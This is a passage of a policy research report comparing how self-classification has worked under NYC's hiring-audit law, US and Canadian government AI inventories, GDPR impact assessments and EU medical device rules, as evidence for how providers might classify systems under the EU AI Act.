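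Documentation for finished products is thinner still. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 AI agents it covers. Some of these agents run on models that have detailed system cards, but a card for the model alone does not describe what the agent can do once it has access to a browser or a company's files.

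All three studies measure whether information is present but provide much less evidence about whether it is accurate. A model card with a completed section on limitations counts as more complete even if the section omits the most serious one. To check accuracy, researchers would have to repeat the tests on the same version of the model with the same tools and settings, and developers often do not publish enough detail for that. The AI Act does not require them to publish this detail. Providers of general-purpose models must give their technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and separate information to companies that build on the model.

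## What happened where AI rules already relied on self-classification

No provider has yet had to classify a system under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but employers in New York City and government departments in the United States and Canada already classify AI tools under other rules. In all three places, the organisation that would bear the duties decides whether those duties apply. These organisations mostly use AI rather than sell it, so they resemble the AI Act's deployers more than its providers.

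### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any "automated employment decision tool", publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the audit result is bad.

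New York City's statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase more narrowly. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The advocacy group CDT (2022) objected to the narrower definition when the rules were still in draft.

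Suppose an employer ranks applicants by weighting a tool's score at 40%, a recruiter's reading of the CV at 40% and a written answer at 20%. The tool's score does not outweigh each of the other criteria, so the employer can say that the law does not apply. If the tool's weight rises to 45% and the CV's falls to 35%, the same software needs an audit.

An employer can also keep the equal weights and still rely mostly on the tool. If recruiters give almost every CV the same mark, the tool's score will largely determine the ranking. The employer's description would be accurate, and relying on it to avoid the audit would be avoision. If recruiters never open the CVs of low-ranked applicants, the claim that they weigh both factors is false, but an outsider would see the same hiring policy in both cases.

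### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

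The other 253 employers with vacancies may have had no such tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. They may also have been unaware of the law, been waiting for an auditor, hidden the report deep in a website or kept an unfavourable audit private. The share of employers that published a required audit could be as low as about 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, or as high as 100%, if only the 14 did. The search results are consistent with either figure, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and outsiders cannot see the basis for that decision.

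Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate how many do not. The term describes what the public can know, not a legal status between compliance and breach.

The researchers also asked employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the best evidence that decisions about scope explain some of the missing audits, but the sample is small, and the answer could mean that a company had no tool or that it considered its tool exempt. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools. That alone does not exempt them, because sole reliance is only one of the law's three tests. Another company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, which is a real limit on use.

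Some of the reports are probably missing for reasons other than scope. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish the results. A poor result could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law, and a company might fear such a lawsuit more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

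The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about lower-paid work, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. A longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The gap is suggestive, but much of that software may only store applications, and some of these companies may not be hiring in New York.

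### What the state auditors found

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the city's system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same set.

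These figures mainly concern the quality of published audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. All of them had therefore already acted as if the law covered their tools. A company that wrongly decided the law did not apply could not have appeared in the sample, so the 17 potential violations cannot be used to estimate how common under-classification is.

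The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools more often. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those two steps would have been the most useful for finding employers that had wrongly placed themselves outside the law, because rejected applicants who never learn that a tool ranked them are unlikely to complain.

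Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the auditors' finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and the agency rarely uses it. The agency's powers may soon matter more because, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has a new commissioner, more staff and money, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

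### Labels in the US federal inventories

US federal agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and label each one themselves. In 2024, the labels showed whether a use affected people's rights, their safety, both or neither. For 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the inventory, merged the first three categories into a single "high-impact" label. Agencies have to answer questions about topics such as testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals for high-impact uses in operation, but not for uses with a lower label.

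Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. About 12% of these, or 445, are high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). That is close to the 13% that CIO Council's *AI in Action* gives for uses affecting rights or safety under the earlier rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for nearly half of the high-impact total, with 215 of its 367 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. A department that runs hospitals is likely to have many high-impact uses, so the differences between agencies are not by themselves evidence that any agency chose the wrong label.

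Tracking the same use across years is more informative. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) linked 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 releases by comparing their identifiers, titles and descriptions, and checked doubtful matches by hand. Of these, 272 had affected rights or safety in 2024. Their labels in 2025 were as follows:

| Label in 2025 | Uses | What the label required |
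|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | Answers about safeguards, once the use was in operation |
| Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | 16 | A written reason for the lower label |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No written reason |

About one in six uses therefore left the top category. The 28 that moved directly to the bottom category lost the most duties, yet agencies had to explain those moves the least. They gave no reason for 18 of them, including all those from Veterans Affairs.

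This could be a sign of steering, but the figures also fit a general relabelling after the categories changed. Of the 1,045 linked uses labelled in 2024 as affecting neither rights nor safety, 143 (about 14%) did not keep an equivalent label, compared with 16% of the higher group. The new definition refers to the same kinds of effects as the old ones, but officials may still have read it differently.

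The written justifications do not settle whether a use was classified correctly. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses labelled "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". Of these, 109 have a justification, but there are only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating the legal definition and saying that the output did not meet it. For one of these entries, LexisNexis Accurint, the description of the outputs was identical in 2024 and 2025, but the label changed from "rights-impacting" to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". The department had left the impact-assessment question blank in 2024, and after the label changed, the question no longer applied.

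Other agencies gave reasons similar to those a provider might use to claim the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that one system's results "can only be utilized for investigative leads" and could not determine enforcement action. The department did not explain how analysts weigh a match. Customs and Border Protection described its facial matching at airline check-in as "an option for travelers, not a requirement". That could be a real limit if travellers know about the alternative and can use it without delay, but the entry alone does not show whether they do or can.

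### The same tool with two labels

In the inventory, agencies also classified some apparently identical or very similar systems differently. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 release. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact, while the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. At Veterans Affairs, two entries for Vivid medical devices had the same label in 2024 and reported the same output in 2025, but only one remained high-impact. Das and colleagues found no explanation in either entry.

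Both labels could be right if the two agencies use PATTERN for different purposes. A bureau that uses the tool to help decide where a prisoner lives affects prisoners differently from an office that studies its accuracy. But the entries do not explain how each agency uses the tool, so an outsider cannot judge the labels from them.

Entries labeled high-impact did not always describe the risks usefully either. About 45% of the entries for high-impact uses in operation (102) left the question about potential impacts blank, and 94 of those came from Veterans Affairs. Many Justice Department entries answered the questions about safeguards by referring to the department's own governance practices. The label did let readers see that information was missing, whereas a blank under a lower label could simply mean that nobody had asked for it.

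Later releases can also remove the information needed to contest a label. In 2024, Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used features including race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, it left the question about demographic variables blank, so a reader with only the newer file would not know the earlier answer existed. Gerchick and colleagues found a similar problem in New York, where employers or auditors posted each new bias audit at the same web address as the old one.

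According to Das and colleagues, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already found incomplete and inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early agency inventories it reviewed. Those findings concern the general quality of the entries and do not show how often impact labels were wrong.

The research by Das and colleagues has a similar limit. It compares what agencies published, not how staff used the systems, and it may have missed uses that agencies renamed. It shows that agencies changed labels without adequate explanation, but not why they did so. Agencies stood to gain from a lower label. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, high-impact uses had to meet minimum risk-management requirements by April 2026, and parts of the Justice Department had not finished the required assessments.

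### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government tries to leave less to judgement by turning the classification into a score. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system and the decisions it supports. The answers produce a percentage, which places the system in one of four levels:

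- Level I: up to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: above 75%

A system at Level I or II may make a decision without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

The questionnaire's questions about risk produce a raw score, and its questions about safeguards, such as consultation and data quality, produce a mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the calculation takes 15% off the raw score. Suppose a benefits system has a raw score of 56%, which puts it at Level III, where an official must decide each case. If the department reports enough safeguards, the score falls to 0.85 × 56%, or about 48%, and the system moves to Level II. Real safeguards may justify the lower level, but a few generous answers about them could also remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, even though the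 decision has not changed.

The questions on risk also leave room for judgement. They ask how reversible a decision's effects are and how strongly it is likely to affect people's rights, health or economic interests. An official might regard a wrongly refused benefit as reversible because the applicant can appeal, but an applicant who loses their home while waiting for the appeal would probably disagree. Because the level is calculated from the answers, readers can easily see which answer changed it if the department publishes them, but the answers themselves may still be wrong.

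The department must also decide whether the directive covers its system, so a missing assessment can be as ambiguous as a missing audit in New York. Research on Canada's separate AI Register, cited by Das and colleagues, suggests that public descriptions would not always help. It found that the register emphasised technical capabilities and efficiency and largely left out human discretion, training and the handling of uncertainty, which an outsider would need to know about to judge how much a system influences a decision. This finding about the register does not show how often departments answer the questionnaire incorrectly.

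### How much room the AI Act leaves for honest error

The closest evidence for the AI Act itself comes from attempts to classify systems before its rules applied. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a study of 106 AI systems used in business. appliedAI judged 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

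The high-risk share of the sample would be 18% if every unclear system turned out to be low-risk, and 58% if every one turned out to be high-risk. Unclear systems therefore outnumbered clearly high-risk ones by more than two to one. A company that resolved each doubt in its own favour could reach a very different result from a cautious one without describing any product falsely.

The 40% figure measures how often one team was uncertain, not how often lawyers would disagree. To measure disagreement, several lawyers would have to classify the same systems independently. They might agree on many cases that the team found unclear and disagree on some that it considered obvious. The study also predates the final Act, and its sample does not represent the whole market. The Commission's draft guidelines have since settled some types of cases, while the final version of the Article 6(3) exemption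 has raised new questions about what counts as a preparatory or narrow task.

Careful people might also disagree because the Act defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. Gasiola and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on how an assessor combines the two. In an invented example, one system has a 1% chance of causing harm rated 100, and another has a 50% chance of causing harm rated 2. If an assessor multiplies the numbers, both systems score 1. An assessor who looks at severity first, as the researchers think the Act implies, would treat the first system as much more serious. Either assessor could defend their method in good faith where the law requires a judgement about risk.

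AI assistants may not remove the uncertainty. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested them on 110 questions about the Act, including some about how to classify particular systems. Only two of the five assistants built for such work consistently did better than the three general-purpose baselines. Experts wrote the marking criteria and a language model judged whether the answers met them, so the test measures errors against expected answers and does not show how often competent lawyers disagree. It also covers the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendments.

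A company could under-classify its system by accident if it relies on one of the weaker assistants. A company that wants a lower category could put the same question to several assistants or law firms and keep only the most favourable answer, though none of these studies observed a company doing so. In a doubtful case, the opinion it keeps may be competent and sincere, and a market surveillance authority that requests the exemption assessment will not learn from it that other advisers disagreed.

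## Data protection impact assessments under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has relied on similar self-classification since May 2018. Under Article 35, an organisation that plans to process personal data decides for itself whether the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people. It must write a data protection impact assessment only if it concludes that a high risk is likely. Organisations keep most of the resulting documents private.

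### How Article 35 works

The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the assessment. If a staffing agency uses software to rank job applicants, the controller is normally the agency, not the company that wrote the software.

Article 35(3) names three kinds of processing that always need an assessment: systematic evaluation of people that leads to automated decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For everything else, controllers can turn to guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators issued jointly in 2017. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those regulators together, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. They list nine signs of high risk:

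- evaluating or scoring people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- processing on a large scale
- matching or combining data sets
- data about vulnerable people, such as children or employees
- innovative use of technology
- processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service

A project that meets two criteria usually needs an assessment, and meeting one is sometimes enough. A controller may still conclude that a project meeting two is not high-risk, but should record its reasons. Each national authority must publish a list of processing that always requires an assessment, and may publish a list of processing that never does.

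The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address them. The GDPR does not prescribe a method. According to *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025), the methods in use include scenario analyses and risk matrices, which combine a rating for likelihood with one for severity.

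If the risk remains high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. Article 36(1) applies this duty where processing "would result in a high risk in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Regulators look at the risk that remains with safeguards in place, although the literal wording covers every project that would be high-risk without them. A controller can therefore avoid the consultation by concluding that its own safeguards reduce the risk enough.

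### Wording that lowers the apparent risk

Suppose the staffing agency's software gives each applicant a score. The project clearly meets the criterion on scoring people and probably meets several others. The agency could describe the project in ways that cast doubt on whether it meets them.

| What the agency writes | Criterion in doubt | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "Organises applications" | Evaluating or scoring people | A score on the recruiters' screens |
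| "Supports recruiters' decisions" | Automated decisions | Logs showing that recruiters almost never depart from the ranking |
| "A pilot at three branches" | Large scale | The number of applicants and the plans for other branches |
| "Standard office software" | Innovative technology | The supplier's description of its model |

If the pilot really is limited to three branches, the description is accurate. If the agency runs a series of such pilots so that none looks large, that is avoision. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale" processing, so the agency would not have to state a false figure.

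A controller can also leave part of the processing out of the assessment. *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) examines the official assessment of Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which warned people that they had been near someone with Covid-19. The critics mainly object that the assessment covered the app's functions but not all of the processing. In particular, they wanted a thorough analysis of the servers that received data from infected users, because the overall risk depended on how easily someone could link those data to a person. They also argue that a promise by the organisations in charge does not protect people from those same organisations. They criticise the method, but do not show that anyone limited the assessment's scope to make the app look safer.

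The rating a controller chooses in an assessment matters as much as the description it writes. In a risk matrix, changing the likelihood from "probable" to "remote" can lower the overall risk by a level even if the possible harm stays the same. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) reports that privacy professionals find likelihood harder to assess than impact. A controller that wants a lower result could therefore adjust the likelihood without writing anything an inspector could easily disprove.

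### What the studies measure

Researchers know little about the quality of these assessments. Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, reviewed 45 studies of privacy impact assessments, a broader category that includes those required by the GDPR. Only four of the studies were quantitative, and the reviewers found methodological weaknesses in the qualitative ones. They concluded that there was still too little evidence on how organisations use the assessments and whether they work.

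Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025 for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026). Half described using a threshold assessment to decide whether a full assessment was necessary, and another nine checked for specific triggers. Some based this decision on the organisation's record of its processing activities, so an incomplete entry could end the process before anyone looked at the risks.

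The interviews also suggest that many assessments are informal. Few participants followed an established method, and 12 of the 26 had no explicit criterion for judging quality. Some thought that assessments neglected the interests of the people whose data were involved. However, a short assessment can still be a good one. One researcher, who had worked on about four "serious" assessments and 20 to 30 less substantial ones, explained that the complexity depended on the processing.

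Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the work seriously. The interviews also provide only participants' accounts of their work, not the assessments themselves. Neither the interviews nor the review of earlier studies can show how often assessments are missing, late or shallow. To measure that, researchers would need access to the files for a sample of projects, including some whose controllers had decided against an assessment.

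### Snap's "My AI"

The UK kept Articles 35 and 36 almost unchanged after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied them to My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into its messaging app Snapchat using OpenAI's technology. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares five versions of Snap's impact assessment.

Snap dated the first version of its assessment 24 February 2023, three days before it launched the chatbot for paying subscribers. It gave all UK users access on 19 April. When the regulator asked to see the assessment in May, Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it. The regulator then issued a formal notice, and by early June it had complete copies of four versions.

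In all four, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant". It marked the risk that remained after safeguards as "high" and "accepted", but did not consult the regulator. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) announced provisional findings that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to children. The regulator proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.

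Snap replied that "high" was a mistake for "medium". A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had settled on "medium" in meetings before the launch, recorded it wrongly and then copied the error into each new version. The regulator found this hard to reconcile with the "careful, thorough and rigorous" process Snap had described, but it accepted the explanation, which meant that Snap had not been obliged to consult it.

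The four early versions look more like poor work than deliberate framing. A company that wanted to avoid the consultation would have written "medium" from the start. The regulator called the early risk tables "cursory" because Snap rated the risks without giving reasons. It had also provisionally found that the first two versions contained no additional safeguards for teenagers, even though Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for them.

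Snap submitted a fifth version of its assessment in November 2023, with a step-by-step account of the processing and reasons for each rating. The regulator accepted it and closed the case in May 2024 without an order or a fine, but did not endorse Snap's conclusions. For example, Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they told a chatbot than about what they typed into a search engine. The regulator accepted this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, and made no finding on whether it was true.

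Some ratings in the fifth version are still unclear. For the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content, Snap combined "probable" and "significant" into an overall risk of "high", which its safeguards reduced to "medium". For sensitive data, the same two ratings produced an overall risk of "medium" before any safeguards. The difference may be justified, because "probable" in the second case seems to describe how likely users were to share such data rather than how likely they were to be harmed. The ICO reports both results without explaining the difference.

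### South Wales Police and facial recognition

South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate to compare the faces of passers-by with watchlists. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court, arguing in part that the force's impact assessment was inadequate. The force had written it under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which imposes the same duties as Article 35 on law enforcement.

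The Divisional Court rejected the challenge in 2019. It held that an assessment fails if it rests on a "demonstrably false" basis or is plainly inadequate. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld the challenge to the same assessment.

The judges rejected some of the criticisms that Bridges and the Information Commissioner had made, because the police had acknowledged that the technology might intrude on privacy and had openly stated that they intended to process "as many individuals as possible" at each deployment. The judges did not find that the police had hidden what the system did.

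The force had wrongly concluded that it would not infringe Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Interference with that right must have a proper legal basis, and the court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court said the "inevitable consequence" was that the force had not properly assessed the risks or the measures to address them.

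On locations, the force had relied partly on a sentence in its assessment stating that it had used the system at events ranging from concerts and sports to indoor arenas. The court pointed out that this described past use and did not limit future use. An AI provider's statement that customers "typically" use a product for low-risk tasks would have the same weakness.

The assessment in this case described the system's basic operation fairly openly but failed because of a legal error. A provider could similarly describe a CV tool accurately and still wrongly conclude that the Article 6(3) exemption covers it.

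### Aena's airport boarding system

The largest fine in these cases went to Aena, which operates Spain's airports and used facial recognition to identify passengers. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, fined it €10,043,002 for breaching Article 35 (BOE, 2026). The law firm CMS describes this as the highest GDPR fine in Spain to date. Aena had written an assessment, but the AEPD found that it did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also temporarily suspended Aena's processing of biometric data.

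Aena (2025) called the case an alleged breach of a "formal obligation" and said it would appeal. But the missing justification is more than a formal problem, because the company has no good reason to scan passengers' faces if a less intrusive method would work just as well.

PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* reports that Aena presented its pilots and the later rollout as independent operations, and that the regulator disagreed because they shared the same purpose and followed similar procedures. The article gives the wrong amount for the fine, so its other details need checking. If its account of the dispute is right, the regulator's reasoning resembles the European Commission's draft rule that providers cannot obtain the AI Act exemption by splitting a system into modules.

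Even so, this would not be a clear case of avoiding the threshold. According to the same article, Aena consulted the regulator twice in 2020 and acknowledged both times that the processing was high-risk. It may have made the argument to defend its earlier assessments, not to avoid writing one. The available evidence shows that the justification was inadequate, but not that Aena misled anyone on purpose.

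In June 2022, well before the fine, the foundation Éticas Data Society requested the assessment under Spain's transparency law and offered to accept a version without the confidential parts. Aena refused, citing trade secrets and airport security, and argued that competitors could use the document to copy its system. *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a decision by Spain's transparency council (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno), upheld the foundation's complaint in April 2023. The law covers Aena because the state owns a majority of the company, so the same request would not have worked against an ordinary private company.

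### Proposals for common lists and a common template

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace the national lists under Article 35 with common EU lists and introduce a common template and method. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that the EU's data protection regulators welcome the harmonisation but want the EDPB to be in charge of it.

These changes are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that the governments were still negotiating the text in May 2026. In July, the digital rights network EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) still treated the changes as a proposal.

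The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), drafted under the existing law and adopted for consultation on 10 March, separately covers purposes, secondary uses, the functions of the processing and the equipment behind it. The consultation ran until 9 June, after which national authorities are due to adopt the final version, either as their only template or as a model that their own templates must be compatible with. According to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, use of the template is voluntary for now but may become mandatory.

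Common lists would remove differences between countries and make it harder to treat a listed activity as low-risk. A controller would still have to recognise its own project in the list, so describing a system as one that "organises applications" could help it avoid being matched to a listed activity. The template would require a controller to account for its servers, which could expose gaps like those critics found in the German app's assessment. But the 2023 study of privacy professionals found that templates helped mainly to demonstrate compliance and were less useful for thinking through data protection itself.

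### What carries over to AI classification

The Snap case suggests that authorities may not correct providers' mistaken AI Act classifications. The regulator obtained every version of Snap's impact assessment and took almost a year to reach a decision, yet it mostly checked whether Snap had considered the right questions. A market surveillance authority that reads an Article 6(3) assessment the same way would catch a provider that gave no reasons, but could miss one whose detailed reasons were mistaken.

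Under the GDPR, a controller describes its own processing, so it can hardly claim not to know how its staff use a scoring tool. It is easier to exclude a use and then ignore it under the AI Act, because an AI provider describes how it intends its customers to use the system.

High risk under Article 35 of the GDPR leads to an assessment and perhaps a consultation, whereas the high-risk category under the AI Act brings many more duties, so providers have more to gain from a lower category than controllers do. But Annex III of the AI Act names particular uses, which should leave less room for honest disagreement than the GDPR's general criteria, such as "large scale".

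None of the cases shows how common misleading descriptions are, because outsiders learn about assessments mainly when something has drawn attention to the project. Bridges went to court, Snap launched a prominent product for an app with 21 million monthly users in the UK, and a foundation pursued Aena. All three organisations had written an assessment. A controller that wrongly decided it did not need one would have left outsiders much less evidence, as did the New York employers that published no audit.

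Article 35 does not require controllers to publish their assessments, and 10 of 21 participants told Wairimu and colleagues that theirs were not available outside the organisation. Regulators' publications may also leave out parts of the assessments. In *Consulta Previa (Art. 36 RGPD)*, a reply from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, to an organisation's consultation about biometric access control, the justification taken from the assessment is blacked out. The known cases therefore overrepresent disputes and public-facing projects. They probably also underrepresent deliberate framing, because a description that makes a project look harmless gives nobody a reason to investigate.

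The GDPR will continue to apply alongside the AI Act, whatever risk category a provider chooses. A staffing agency that scores applicants with a supposedly low-risk tool may still have to assess the processing under Article 35 of the GDPR, and could discover that the provider's classification is wrong. But it would have less information than if the tool were classified as high-risk. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's instructions when they write their impact assessments, and a provider that has placed its system in a lower category does not have to supply those instructions.

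## Medical devices: classification by the maker's claims

Medical device law is the closest precedent for the AI Act's use of purpose statements, because device makers, like AI providers, describe products that other people will use. Regulators have used such descriptions to classify software for years, so there are court rulings, a well-documented dispute and a few measurements to learn from.

### A definition from the same family of laws

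The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, and the AI Act both follow the New Legislative Framework. This framework is the EU's common model for product safety law and is built around conformity assessment before sale.

The MDR defines a device's intended purpose as the use the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material or statements, and in the clinical evaluation. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines the term in almost the same way, but lists technical documentation instead of the clinical evaluation.

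A clinical evaluation assesses the evidence that a device is safe and works as claimed. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) stresses that makers need clinical evidence for every medical claim. Each medical claim a company adds therefore increases the evidence it must provide, and a company that makes no medical claims doesn't have to provide any under the MDR.

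Under the same guidance, which is not legally binding, whether software is a medical device depends on its having a medical purpose, not on the risk of harm. An app that could badly mislead a sick person therefore stays outside the MDR if its maker intends it for fitness.

### Two rulings on purpose and function

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main principle in *Brain Products* (2012). The case concerned ActiveTwo, a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. A competitor wanted to stop its sale because the seller, BioSemi, had not certified it as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use.

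The legal definition covered products for investigating a "physiological process", and ActiveTwo was one. But the Court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. It gave the example of sports equipment that measures how organs work but has no medical use. ActiveTwo did not become a medical device just because a doctor could have used it for diagnosis.

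In *Snitem* (2017), the Court considered a Philips program for hospitals that used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. It held that this function was a medical device even though software does not act directly on the body. Functions that only store or transmit data are not medical devices, so a program can contain some modules that are devices and others that are not. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter, because they treat modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

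After *Brain Products*, the maker of a general measuring instrument can largely decide whether to enter the medical market. A company whose software checks a named patient's prescription for dangerous doses has less room to steer its classification after *Snitem*. It would struggle to present the product as office software, because the function has hardly any purpose except a medical one.

### How Rule 11 sets the class

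Software that qualifies as a medical device falls into class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of class I software normally assess it themselves, while a notified body must assess software in the higher classes. Before the MDR, most stand-alone software was in class I, according to Sidley's *Software as Medical Device* (2019).

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software for monitoring physiological processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

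Suppose a company has software that reads a pulse from a sensor. The wordings below are hypothetical, but the first two are close to examples in the coordination group's guidance.

| What the company writes | Result under the MDR | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| "Shows your pulse while you exercise" | Not a medical device | No |
| "Alerts you to irregular heartbeats to detect arrhythmia" | Class IIa or higher | Yes |
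| "Warns intensive-care staff of life-threatening changes in heart rate" | Class IIb | Yes |

The company could not truthfully make the second claim for software that only counts beats, so the difference is partly in the product. But if the software already recognises irregular rhythms, the company could leave that ability out of its description and call the display a "rhythm view" for athletes.

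The wording also affects the software's category under the AI Act. Software that stays outside the MDR, or in class I, avoids the third-party assessment requirement that would make it high-risk under Article 6(1).

Rule 11 leaves makers little room to choose a low class for medical software. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that virtually no medical device software is in class I under the current text. The consultancy Johner Institute describes an official example in which software controls a class IIa infrared scanner and also examines the images for melanoma. Examining the images for melanoma puts the software in class III.

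Rule 11 does not change the boundary between medical and non-medical software. It may even give companies more reason to avoid medical claims, because they can no longer make those claims with an inexpensive class I declaration and have to pay for a notified body instead. This is a prediction from the incentives, and the available evidence does not show how many companies have dropped a medical claim because of the rule.

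### The American test of intent

US law also depends on intended use, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consider more than the maker's words. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, it can establish a company's objective intent from the company's expressions, the design or composition of the product, or the circumstances of its distribution. Counting design as evidence of purpose brings the test closer to a capability-based one.

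Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if the company intends it to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA also has a "general wellness" policy of not enforcing device rules against low-risk products that companies intend only for wellness. Both the law and the policy give companies a reason to describe their products as wellness products.

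If a device falls outside these exceptions, the company usually needs FDA permission to sell it. The most common form is 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

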